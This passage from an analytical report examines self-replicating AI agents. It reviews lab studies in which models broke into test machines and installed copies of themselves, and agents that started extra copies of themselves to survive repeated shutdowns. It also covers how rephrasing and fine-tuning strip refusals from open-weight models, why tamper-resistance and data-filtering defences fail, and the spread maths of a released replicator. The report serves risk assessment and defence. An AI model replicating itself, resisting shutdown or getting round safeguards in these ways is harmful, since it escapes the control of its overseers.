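| ShinyHunters affiliates | No sign of the agents spreading | Attackers used a stolen key | Mostly, under human direction | No sign of copies |
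| JadePuffer | No sign of it | Collected keys for AI services | Yes, during the attack | No sign of copies |

None of these cases passes all four tests. The "Skynet" design comes closest, but the evidence that it works is the weakest, since nobody has published an observation of it breaking into a system. The agents that demonstrably worked were directed by people who had little need for them to reproduce.

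The recent warnings about AI worms are based on research, not an outbreak. The University of Toronto has tested one inside a closed network. Anthropic researchers William Zhou and Daniel Freeman say that small models may be only months away from spreading between household devices without human help, according to an AFP report in The Herald. They say their estimate of how far such a worm could spread is rough, partly because it relies on a single past botnet, Kimwolf. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, told AFP that nobody had independently verified the work. He thinks people using AI to improve their hacking are currently a bigger threat than AI systems going rogue.

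GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* asked experts to estimate the danger and concluded that AI companies should test their models for this capability. It rates all its estimates as highly uncertain because it consulted few experts and the evidence was fragmentary. A replicator could also exist that nobody has noticed. A small population on neglected machines might look like ordinary malware, particularly if it used a local model instead of sending requests to an AI company. Still, a large and growing population would have to keep attacking new machines, and the decoys described here are designed to detect such attacks.

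### Why an attacker might want copies, and why most might not

The most obvious benefit is free computing power. Symantec also notes that using a stranger's model hides the attackers' identity and avoids a provider's account bans. The security vendor Fidelis Security adds that one person can supervise many agents at once, so computing power limits the number of attacks more than the operator's attention does. If the agents run on many machines, the operator can also lose some machines without losing the whole operation.

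But attackers can get much of this resilience without a self-copying AI agent. Akamai's *Decentralized Threat* describes a conventional mining program that reached the company's decoy AI server. Infected machines communicate directly, so defenders have no single control server to block, and the program restarts itself if it stops. A language model might help such a program get into unfamiliar systems, but the program would then have to carry a large file or call an outside service, and either would give defenders something else to look for.

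Miners earn more the longer they stay hidden, and the one Akamai found limits itself to half of a machine's processing power to avoid attention. Uncontrolled copying would make a miner easier to detect, because several copies might land on the same machine and slow it down, or run up a bill so large that the owner of a hijacked model would notice.

"Skynet" was also vulnerable because it borrowed models. Such an agent must send its instructions to whoever runs the model it has found, in this case Symantec. Whoever runs the model can also control the replies the agent acts on, so a defender or a rival criminal could in principle tell it to stop or to work for someone else. A weight-based agent would avoid this problem but need more powerful machines.

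Criminals need to control the copies so that the money or data reaches them. A copy that changes its instructions may stop sending anything, or attack a target that brings in the police. Spies have even less reason to let copies spread freely. In the Russian case, Anthropic identified more than 20 targeted organisations, mostly connected to Ukraine, defence or diplomacy. A copy that spread to an unrelated company would risk exposing the group's tools without collecting anything the group wanted.

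These incentives favour agents that spread widely but stay under their operator's control. They are weaker for a vandal or a merely curious experimenter, because neither needs the copies to report back. A profit-seeking criminal could also create an independent population by accident. If the agents had learned to find their own models and machines, arresting the operator would not necessarily stop them.

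## What do AI models do when a person tells them to copy themselves?

Nobody knows whether a commercial model would have refused the "Skynet" instructions, but laboratory experiments give some idea of how models respond to such orders. Researchers tell a model to replicate, then record whether it complied and, if so, whether the copy worked. These results need separate figures because refusal and lack of skill are different obstacles for a builder, even when they lead to the same number of copies. A model that refuses nine times in ten but otherwise always succeeds makes as many copies as one that always agrees but fails nine times in ten. The builder can start working around refusals immediately, but needs a better harness or a better model to overcome a lack of skill.

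### Fudan University's tests

The first widely reported results came from Fudan University in Shanghai. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) tested two open-weight models and reported that both copied themselves. According to Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself*, Meta's model succeeded in five of ten trials and Alibaba's in nine.

Three months later, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 32 systems, each built on a different open-weight model. Each system had ten attempts. The researchers ordered it to copy itself to a second machine and gave it the credentials for obtaining that machine, but no instructions on how to do it. The system had to transfer its own weights and code, install software that the researchers had deliberately left out,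 and start everything up. An attempt counted as a success if both the model and its harness were running on the new machine and responded to messages.

Eleven of the 32 systems copied themselves at least once, and the best did so in seven of ten attempts. The smallest successful model had about 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and could run on a mid-range personal computer. The correlation between success and scores on LiveBench, a public benchmark of general ability, was 0.69, and no model that scored below 39 made a copy.

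The exact rates may be unreliable because the paper is inconsistent. Parts of it list nine successful systems instead of 11, and it gives the 14-billion-parameter model's success rate as 10% in one place and 30% in another, which would be one or three successful copies in ten attempts.

Pan and colleagues do not report how often models refused. The obstacles they classify are all technical, such as an unsuitable command or a badly prepared software environment. They also urge developers to make future models reject such orders more often, "instead of always agreeing to do self-replication", which suggests that refusals were rare or absent. That would not be surprising, because the researchers controlled both machines and had handed over the credentials, so nothing about the request looked like a crime.

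*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the quality of 19 such studies. It rated the 2025 Fudan study "weakly plausible" as evidence that AI systems can replicate autonomously. The only other replication study in the review provided evidence against this, so the review rated the overall evidence "speculative". These labels describe the strength and direction of the evidence, not the probability of a disaster, and cover models available up to mid-2025.

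One of the review's general concerns is that artificial tests may not predict how models behave in real use. Researchers told the model to copy itself, which greatly weakens the tests as evidence about AI systems that escape on their own initiative. This matters much less for a deliberate builder, who would give the same order. The more serious weakness here is that the Fudan systems received a spare machine on request, whereas a builder without one would have to get it.

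### When the model has to break in first

The Palisade study removed that help. In most runs, Air and colleagues set up two simulated machines on an isolated network. One held the agent, and the other ran a web application they had built with a single security flaw. They gave the agent the target's name and ordered it to break in and install a working copy of a model there. They did not tell it what the flaw was or help it during the run. In total, they did more than 1,000 runs, using 22 versions of the instructions and four common types of flaw.

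The researchers tracked eight milestones. Four concerned the break-in: finding the application, obtaining login details, logging in and gaining full control of the machine. The other four concerned the copying: finding the model's files, transferring them, starting the model and getting an answer from it. A run counted as a success once the new copy answered, even if it could not copy itself again.

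The four Qwen models copied their own weights, while the three Claude and three GPT models installed the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model. The Qwen agents also handed the copying to a second agent, because a single session might have exceeded the amount of text the model could process. The Claude and GPT agents did everything in one session. Comparisons within the Claude and GPT families are therefore more reliable than comparisons between those families and Qwen.

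The table gives each model's results against the first target.

| Model | Refused | Working copies, refusals excluded | Working copies, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 77 of 124 (62%) | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 1 of 26 (4%) | 0 of 25 (0%) | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0 of 31 (0%) | 4 of 31 (13%) | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11 of 59 (19%) | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0 of 36 (0%) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
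| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 of 43 (14%) | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 of 40 (10%) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72.5% |
| GPT-5 | 3 of 50 (6%) | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42 of 127 (33%) | 0 of 85 (0%) | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46 of 82 (56%) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |

Breaking into the target was easier for the Claude and GPT models than getting the copied model to run there. GPT-5 gained full control of the target in 45 of the 47 runs it did not refuse, but it never got the copied model to start. Claude Opus 4.5 gained control in all 37 of its runs, started the model in 26, and got an answer from it in only six. Opus 4.6, released three months later, started the model in 34 of 36 runs and got an answer in 29. Most of the progress between these models was therefore in moving a very large file and setting up the software to run it.

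Qwen3.5-122B gained full control in 30 of the 47 runs it did not refuse, launched the second agent in 15, found the model's files in 12 and copied them in nine. All nine copies worked. The counts do not show why half of those 30 runs stopped before the second agent started. Air and colleagues report that failures after that point usually came from too much text or a transfer that took too long, not from a lack of ability. They did not tune the harness for any of the Qwen models or fine-tune a model for the task, so a determined builder could probably get better results.

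### Three copies in a row

Air and colleagues tested in two ways whether a copy could go on to make another.

The researchers saved the state of machines on which Qwen3.5-122B had installed a working copy of itself, then restarted those copies against a new target with a different flaw. They repeated this with the next generation. Excluding refusals, the success rate was 19% at the first stage, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. With one attempt at each stage, the model would complete all three about once in 900 tries, even if it never refused. The falling rate does not show that copies get worse with each generation, because the targets also differed.

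The other test ran without interruption on four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one set of instructions on the first machine and then left it alone. It broke into the second machine, installed a copy of itself and passed on the instructions. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the next copy to the fourth. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The last copy was working when the researchers ended the experiment.

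This is the clearest demonstration so far that an AI agent can replicate across several machines without help, but it is much weaker evidence of how often that would happen. At the 33% success rate from the earlier runs, three successes in a row would occur about once in 27 tries, and the researchers describe only one such chain.

Air and colleagues also gave each machine a preset link to the next, so no copy had to search for a victim. Every target had suitable graphics processors, a simple flaw and none of the defences that companies normally use. The applications also stored login details for the underlying machine, which real applications rarely do. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would probably be finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough. They did not test that step, but they published a simulator of how fast copies might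 spread under different assumptions.

In some successful runs, the agent worked out that the model was publicly available and downloaded a fresh copy instead of copying the weights from the first machine. Nobody had suggested this. Opus 4.6 did it most often. A weight-based replicator therefore does not always have to transfer its own weights if the model is public.

### What the refusal counts show

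Palisade's headline success rates exclude runs in which the model refused. That makes sense for measuring what a model can do, but it hides a difference between models. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B both succeeded in 33% of the runs they did not refuse. Across all runs, Qwen made a copy 27% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 15%, so refusals cut GPT-5.4's success rate by more than half.

The OpenAI models refused more often with each release, from 6% for GPT-5 to 33% for GPT-5.1 and 56% for GPT-5.4. The Claude models did not follow this pattern. Opus 4 never refused, Opus 4.5 refused in six of 43 runs, and Opus 4.6 refused in four of 40. The difference between the last two is too small to be meaningful. Opus 4.6 was the most capable model in the study and one of the less likely to refuse. It faced the same target and instructions as GPT-5.4, and the gap between their refusal rates is much larger than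 chance would explain.

The same model can refuse at very different rates. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs at the first stage, none of 114 at the second and 327 of 421 at the third, although its weights did not change. The researchers attribute the high rate at the third stage to how they had presented the task. A figure such as 62% is therefore an average over one team's wordings, and another team could get a very different number from the same model.

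The newest Claude and GPT models in the study came out in February and March 2026. Hintze's survey included a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, but a filter blocked the request, so the result does not show how often a newer model would refuse an order like Palisade's.

### How much do refusals slow a builder down?

Someone who wants a replicator can keep trying after a failed run. If each run has the same chance *p* of success and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* runs is

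1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Qwen3.5-122B made a working copy in 9 of 124 runs, so *p* is about 0.073, and a builder would need 40 runs for a 95% chance of at least one copy. If the model never refused, *p* would be 9 out of 47, or about 0.19, and 15 runs would be enough. The same calculation for the other models that both refused and succeeded at meaningful rates gives:

| Model | Runs needed for a 95% chance | Runs needed if it never refused |
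|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 10 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 2 |

On these assumptions, refusals add 25 runs for Qwen3.5-122B. Air and colleagues say that renting hardware for that model costs $5 to $8 an hour and that a replication takes 30 to 60 minutes. Even if every extra run lasted an hour at the higher price, refusals would add only $200. A builder could also switch to Qwen3.6-27B, which needs fewer attempts and runs on hardware costing $1 to $2 an hour. These costs cover only attacks on targets that researchers had designed to be vulnerable.

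If a model refuses a share *r* of runs, the number of runs needed to produce a copy rises by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − r). That factor is 2.6 at a 62% refusal rate, 10 at 90%, and 100 at 99%. At 99%, Qwen3.5-122B would need about 1,560 runs, which would take 65 days of continuous computing if each lasted an hour, though refused runs would presumably end much sooner. Someone who kept trying could therefore eventually get a copy even from a model that refuses 99 times out of 100, provided that each attempt is independent of the others.

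However, the runs are not independent, as the jump from 0% to 78% shows. Suppose, as an extreme case, that Qwen3.5-122B always refuses 62% of wordings and never refuses the rest. A builder who picks one wording at random and never changes it has at most a 38% chance of ever getting a copy. Refusals would barely delay a builder who changes the wording after each one, because they would need fewer than three wordings on average to find one that works, and then about 15 runs to get a copy.

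Repeated attempts can work only if the target has a flaw that the model can exploit. Repeated failures against a real company could also alert someone, who might fix the flaw. An API provider might notice the refused requests and close the builder's account. A builder with a downloaded model avoids that risk and can remove the refusals by fine-tuning.

Refusals might matter more after launch, when nobody is there to rephrase the request. If each copy would otherwise make two more on average, but 62% of copies refuse, the reproduction number falls from 2 to 0.76 and the line of copies dies out. But copies of Qwen have the same weights and can inherit the same instructions, so a wording that worked once may well work again. A builder has a reason to pass on that wording, and the copies in any line that spreads will probably be ones that comply.

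### Do the models object to copying or to hacking?

When Qwen models refused in the Palisade tests, they often described the task as unauthorised access, objecting to the break-in rather than the replication. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence similarly described the experiment in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* as an agent "performing a sequence of fairly standard cybersecurity intrusion tasks".

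The Fudan results fit this explanation. The agents had permission to use the second machine, and the researchers don't mention any of them objecting. But the Fudan models were older and may have refused fewer requests of every kind. Neither team tested the explanation directly by ordering the same model to copy itself both to a machine its user owns and to one it has to break into, and then comparing the refusals.

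An experiment at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is separate from the Fudan group, shows how self-copying can be a routine step in an ordinary task. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked each agent to keep an online service available while an automated process kept shutting down running copies of the service. They did not tell the agents to replicate, but each agent was itself part of the service, so starting another copy meant replicating.

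Of the 21 model configurations, 18 started at least one new copy in some of their runs, and six did so in every run. Only seven ever set up a separate service that the shutdowns couldn't reach, which was the solution the researchers intended. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this most often, succeeding 70% of the time. Many of the others kept adding copies to the service that was being cut back.

This is self-replication only in a loose sense, because administrators routinely start extra copies of a service and the agents had the access to do so. It still matters for refusals, because a model trained to decline when someone says "copy yourself" might not recognise the same act as part of a maintenance job. Liu and colleagues summarise an earlier version of the experiment in which some highly capable models respected limits on copying, so the behaviour does not depend only on ability.

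If models refuse mostly because of the hacking, they will have little reason to refuse builders such as Sigil Wen, whose Automaton agents are supposed to rent their servers rather than break into them. Refusals would then hinder criminals more than they hinder people who want replicators to exist for their own sake.

### What the written rules cover

The best-known company rules on replication cover when a company may release a model and what protections it needs, not how the model should answer a user. They have also become less strict about replication. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at first required the stricter ASL-3 safeguards for models capable of autonomous replication. In 2024, Anthropic made replication a "checkpoint" that did not require those safeguards, and the 2026 version removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds.

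OpenAI made a similar change to its Preparedness Framework. As Pan and colleagues describe it, an earlier version reserved its highest risk level for abilities that included surviving profitably and replicating "in the wild given minimal human instruction". The second version moved replication from the capabilities that OpenAI tracks to a research category, so replication no longer affects whether a model can be released. Neither change means the companies stopped training their models to refuse. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 both came out after OpenAI made the change, and GPT-5.4 refused far more often than GPT-5 did.

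International statements on self-replication tend to be about AI systems that copy themselves without permission. Pan and colleagues quote a consensus statement by Bengio and other scientists that no AI should be able to copy itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". In their statement from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, ministers likewise warned of replication without human approval or permission. Someone who builds a self-replicating agent on purpose gives that approval, so neither statement, read literally, covers the first copy, though both could apply to later copies that nobody approved.

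The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed a simpler rule, also quoted by Pan and colleagues, that AI systems must not attempt to replicate themselves, whether or not they succeed. The rule applies even when a user asks for the copy. Russell considers it fairly easy to define and to check automatically, at least for simple attempts. But the rule is about a system replicating itself, and when Claude installed a Qwen model in the Palisade tests, it was copying a different model.

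## How easily can refusals be removed from a model whose weights are public?

Any refusals by the models in the Palisade tests came from their developers' training. But anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can train it further, and a little extra training stops most refusals. Developers have had very little success in making refusals last, though they have had some in keeping knowledge of dangerous biology out of models.

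### Why further training removes refusals

A language model gets most of its knowledge and skill from pretraining, in which it learns to predict text from an enormous collection. Its developer then trains it on a much smaller set of examples, some of which show it declining harmful requests. Both stages use the same basic operation. A program measures how far the model's output is from the example, a quantity called the loss, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it:

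new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The gradient gives the change in the loss for a small change in each weight, and η is a small number that sets the size of the adjustment. Researchers call each adjustment a step, and often measure a safeguard's strength by how many steps it takes to remove it.

Someone who has downloaded a model can use gradient descent to train it on examples in which it complies. They don't need to know which weights produce refusals, because the gradient gives the direction in which to adjust each weight.

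The model keeps most of its skill after its refusals are removed, because refusal training never took that skill away. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier work by Jain and colleagues that describes fine-tuning as adding a "wrapper" on top of abilities that stay in place. A model that refuses to break into a server still has the knowledge of servers it had before, so the owner only has to change its response to the request.

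In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning could undo a model's safety training even when the person doing it meant no harm. Someone who trains a model to write better sales emails could therefore weaken its refusals by accident.

### What it costs

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that dozens of steps of hostile fine-tuning have consistently undone the leading safety-training methods. They write that even an attack on a model that resists thousands of steps might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They also report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards. A builder who finds a suitable one can use it without doing any training.

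A model can lose its refusals without losing much skill. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models. It scored each tampered model from 0 to 1 on how compliant, specific and convincing its answers to harmful requests were, and counted only those that had lost at most a tenth of their score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering. All 21 had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but larger models don't seem to be more resistant. In a smaller follow-up, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 0.86 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.93.

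Careless tampering does more damage to a model's abilities. When Hossain and colleagues looked for the most harmful version without regard to skill, one Qwen model's score on the general test fell from 59% to 18%. A model weakened that much might agree to replicate itself but fail to do it.

Even a small loss of capability could matter to a self-replicating agent, because copying takes several steps and the losses multiply. If fine-tuning made Qwen3.5-122B 10% less likely to complete each of the eight milestones in the Palisade test, its success rate would fall from 19% to about 8%, barely above its 7% rate with refusals in place.

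Builders would probably do better than that assumption implies. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI removed the refusals from gpt-oss-120b, one of the company's open-weight models. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and with mild tuning the model kept its scores on benchmarks such as a difficult science test. Another version, also trained on hacking exercises, did slightly better than the original on the hardest ones, though the difference was within the margin of error. These exercises required the model to work as an agent, so they are closer to replication than question-answering tests are. But neither OpenAI nor Palisade fine-tuned a model to replicate, so nobody has measured the effect directly.

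A builder would need to remove the refusals only once, because every copy of the modified weights would also lack them. The exception is an agent that downloads a fresh model instead of copying its own, as some did in the Palisade runs. If it downloaded the developer's original version, the new copy would still have the refusals.

### Training a model to resist tampering

One defence tries to anticipate the attacker. In a method called TAR, the developer repeatedly simulates hostile fine-tuning while the model is still in training, then adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack achieves less. In simplified form, the training minimises

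loss on ordinary tasks + λ × success of the simulated attack

where λ sets how much ordinary skill the developer will give up for resistance. Another method, circuit breaking, works on the model's internal activity. The developer trains the model so that harmful requests produce activity unrelated to what they produced before, while harmless requests produce much the same activity as ever. The harmful request then no longer leads to a useful answer.

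Papers proposing such defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples. According to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers test the defences, the best withstand only several hundred training steps. This may be partly because developers train against a narrow range of attacks, while an attacker can try other settings until one works.

Hossain and colleagues tested this with 40 trials, each using different settings, for every pairing of model and attack. A version of Llama protected with TAR did somewhat better than the ordinary version, with a worst score 0.12 lower. But its accuracy on the general test was about 18%, against 45% for the ordinary model. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format. Two other defences cut the Llama models' accuracy to between 7% and 9%, and tampering still made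 the models harmful.

The defences did better against a weaker attack, which was limited to 64 steps and used harmful material in only 2% of the examples. A tuned version of one defence, Booster, reduced a Qwen model's score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, none of the tuned defences kept the score below 0.82. Such methods might protect a model from accidental damage or a limited attack, but a builder who has the weights has no reason to limit the attack in this way.

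Casper and colleagues doubt that any method could do more than make refusals harder to remove, because enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. An attacker who removes the refusals by fine-tuning can then still fail to get a useful answer, because they also have to teach the model the subject.

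O'Brien and colleagues tested this with biology relevant to weapons. Their filter searched each training document for words from a list. In one version, it discarded every document with at least two matches, about 8% of the pretraining collection. In another, a small language model reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without filtering, and compared them on questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself.

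The filtered models performed much worse than the others on the removed subject and about as well on unrelated ones. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what the researchers' circuit-breaking models withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text also quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not affect the filtered models' performance on the removed subject.

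The resistance looks less impressive when measured in money. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which would cost $85 to $136 at the $5 to $8 an hour that Air and colleagues give for a slightly older pair. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred training steps can cheaply run thousands more. They expect the training material to be harder to get than the computing. The collection used in the attack, together with related collections and tests, cost more than $200,000 to build, according to its creators, and dangerous material might be harder to assemble.

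Filtering also fails if someone supplies the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it. Adding circuit breaking blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

Other results suggest that data filtering could become more effective. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. In their largest models, filtering slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in computing power, and the effect grew with model size. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the largest of these models had only 1.8 billion parameters. The trend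 may therefore not hold for models big enough to run an agent.

A later attack raised doubts about what the step counts in *Deep Ignorance* measure. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) showed that two sets of weights can produce the same outputs but learn at different speeds. Suppose a toy model's output is *a* × *b*. The output is 1 when *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, and also when *a* = 10 and *b* = 0.1, so a user could not tell the two versions apart. But one small training step changes the output in proportion to *a*² + *b*², which is 2 in the first version and about 100 in the second. The second version therefore initially learns about 50 times faster, although it contains no extra knowledge.

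Large models can be rewritten in a similar way. Rosati and colleagues rewrote the filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* and fine-tuned it for 293 steps on questions about the removed subject. The rewritten model then answered 69.3% of those questions correctly, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model and 58.5% for the filtered model without rewriting. They also rewrote the unfiltered model so that it learned more slowly than the filtered one, which made it look more resistant even though it had been trained on all the dangerous text.

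Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may give little or no resistance once the form of the weights is taken into account, but their results on new questions don't fully support this. On those questions, the rewritten filtered model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered one 60.0%, though with only three runs of each, the gap could partly be chance. Some of the 69.3% may come from memorised answers. The experiment is good evidence against treating a number of steps as a guarantee, but weaker evidence that filtering achieves nothing.

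### Testing the worst version before release

A developer who can't prevent tampering can at least find out what it would produce. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI had Wallace and colleagues act as a skilled attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing power. They removed the model's refusals, then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. They trained the biology version on specialist data and taught it to use a web browser better, and they trained the hacking version on 264 competition exercises.

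The biology version improved considerably, partly because it had stopped refusing. It still did worse than o3, an OpenAI model available only through the company's own services, on three of the company's four biology tests. OpenAI had removed or reduced some of the biological material in gpt-oss's training data, but this filtering appeared to have little effect, since the model did about as well in biology as a similar OpenAI model without the same reduction.

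The hacking version barely improved. The original model had never refused the hacking exercises, so removing refusals gained nothing. Most of its failures came from mismanaging its time, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches. None of the versions completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach its "High" risk level in either field.

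This kind of test protects nobody if the developer releases the model whatever the result, and it only assesses the risk at the time it is run. Nine months after the gpt-oss release, Palisade reported that open-weight Qwen models could break into its simple targets and copy themselves. OpenAI also did not test for replication. Wallace and colleagues skipped the company's third risk category, AI self-improvement, because they thought the model was far from dangerous in that area and that a little extra training would not much change its general abilities as an agent.

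Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends making the test a necessary step, because a developer who releases a model also releases a range of possible modified versions of it.

### Would these defences stop replication?

Filtering training data works best when the knowledge to be removed is precise and confined to a small share of documents. Developers of biological models can sometimes separate such knowledge cleanly. For example, Evo 2's developers trained it on genomes but left out those of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The knowledge needed to copy an agent is harder to separate from the rest of the data.

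| What the agent has to do | Who does the same thing every day | Which replicators need it |
|---|---|---|
| Rent a server and pay for it | Web developers | Those that pay their way |
| Copy files and install software | System administrators | All of them |
| Start a model and check that it answers | Anyone who runs an open-weight model | Weight-based ones |
| Break into a machine | Security testers | Those that steal computing power |

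A developer who removed the first three skills would have a model that couldn't deploy a website or set up another AI model. Programmers are among the main customers for agents, and they would choose a different one. Because these skills are also used in ordinary programming work, they would be easy to restore. Manuals for server administration are free and plentiful, whereas teaching a model dangerous biology requires expert material.

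A more selective filter could remove only texts about AI systems copying themselves from the training data. The model would lose little ordinary skill, and it might be less likely to come up with the idea unprompted. But someone who builds a self-replicating agent on purpose supplies the idea in the instructions, and the model can then carry it out with general skills.

Tamper-resistant training could in principle have an even narrower aim, such as making a model fail whenever it handles its own weights. But installing a copy of Qwen for a replicator can involve the same files and commands as installing one for a customer. Air and colleagues note that large model transfers are routine in the industry. A model that reliably failed at them would be useless to many people who download open-weight models. The published defences also fail against determined tampering, even when the forbidden behaviour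 is much easier to recognise.

Filtering is also unlikely to make refusals last. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for knowledge but not for propensities, such as willingness to comply with a harmful request. A model's willingness to copy itself is also a propensity. O'Brien's team tested models that other researchers had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data.

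The one exception to this argument is a model made only for a purpose such as translation or medical advice, whose developer could leave out server administration with little loss to users. That would be worth doing if it took little effort, but someone building a self-replicating agent would have no reason to pick such a model while general ones were available.

### Could a developer filter out hacking?

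Hacking is the most promising target for filtering because it is more specialised than copying files, and a replicator that steals its machines needs it. But Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones. To fix a flaw, a programmer needs to understand how someone could exploit it. A model might also work out some attacks from ordinary knowledge of how websites and databases work, though nobody has shown how much it could recover that way.

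To stop a builder, the filter would have to remove nearly all of the model's hacking skill. Going by the Palisade results, a builder using Qwen3.6-27B without its refusals would need about 8 runs for a 95% chance of getting a copy. If filtering made successful break-ins ten times rarer and changed nothing else, the builder would need 89 runs. At an hour per run and $2 an hour, those would cost under $180. On real networks, the risk of detection would be a bigger obstacle than the cost. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve three-quarters of the hardest hacking exercises. They thought that many attempts would be practical in private but likely to deter an attacker trying to stay hidden on a live system.

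An agent can also look things up. In a University of Toronto experiment reported in Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks*, an AI worm exploited flaws that had become public only after its model's training ended. It read the published security advisories and worked out attacks from them. The filtered biology models likewise succeeded once they had the right passage. The worm experiment doesn't directly test filtering, since the worm's model was unfiltered, and a model with no background in hacking might not know what to search for or how to use what it found. Casper and colleagues say that, as far as they know, nobody has directly compared models with and without the relevant knowledge on complex tasks when both have search tools.

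Filtering hacking out of training data might therefore slow down criminals who want a worm, but only if every capable open-weight model lacked the skill. It would not affect agents designed to rent their servers, such as Automaton's.

### Fine-tuning sold by a provider

Some API providers also sell fine-tuning. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a private version of its model and runs it on its own servers. This can weaken refusals too, but the customer never receives the weights.

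The provider therefore has defences that the publisher of an open-weight model lacks. It can inspect the examples and refuse the job, mix in safety training, test the result, and repair or delete the model if it fails. Hossain and colleagues point out that methods that act during or after fine-tuning depend on this central control. The short, diluted attack that Booster handled well is also closer to what a provider might face, because a customer who uploads only harmful examples is easy to catch.

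Customers can get past inspection by hiding a few harmful examples among many harmless ones, or by training in a behaviour that appears only later. Casper and colleagues list reliable detection of disguised data as an unsolved problem. But a customer who gets past the checks still has only an account, not the model's weights, so they cannot build a weight-based replicator from it. If they build an API-based one, all its copies call the same modified model, and the provider can cut them off by withdrawing that model once it notices the misuse. The copies would then need another model that complies, such as an open-weight one that someone has already modified.

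## Could a deliberately released replicator survive and multiply outside a laboratory?

A modified open-weight model will comply with a builder's instructions to replicate, but the copies also have to last. Whether they do depends on how long a copy takes to make another one and how long it runs before something stops it. Three research groups have published evidence on the copying time under easy conditions. Nobody tried to remove the copies in those studies, so how long a copy would last is mostly guesswork.

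### The reproduction number

Suppose a copy makes a new working copy every *T* days on average and lasts *L* days on average. It then makes L / T copies in its lifetime, so its reproduction number is

R = L / T

A copy that takes two days to reproduce and lasts six days has an R of 3. The earlier calculation for self-funding agents works the same way, with *T* as the time an agent needs to save enough money to pay for another copy.

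When R is below 1, each generation is smaller than the one before. A builder who releases 100 copies with an R of 0.8 can expect 80 in the next generation, 64 in the one after, about 11 in the tenth and one in the twentieth. Releasing 1,000 copies instead would delay extinction by only about ten generations.

When R is above 1, the population grows on average, but a young line can still die out by bad luck. Let *x* be the chance that a line starting from one copy eventually dies out. Either something removes that copy before it reproduces, which has a probability of 1/(1 + R), or it reproduces first, which has a probability of R/(1 + R). If it reproduces, there are two copies, and both of their lines have to die out, which has a probability of *x*². So

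x = 1/(1 + R) + x² × R/(1 + R)

When R is above 1, a line started by one copy has probability x = 1/R of dying out. If ten copies are released, the replicator dies out only if all ten lines do, which has probability (1/R)¹⁰.

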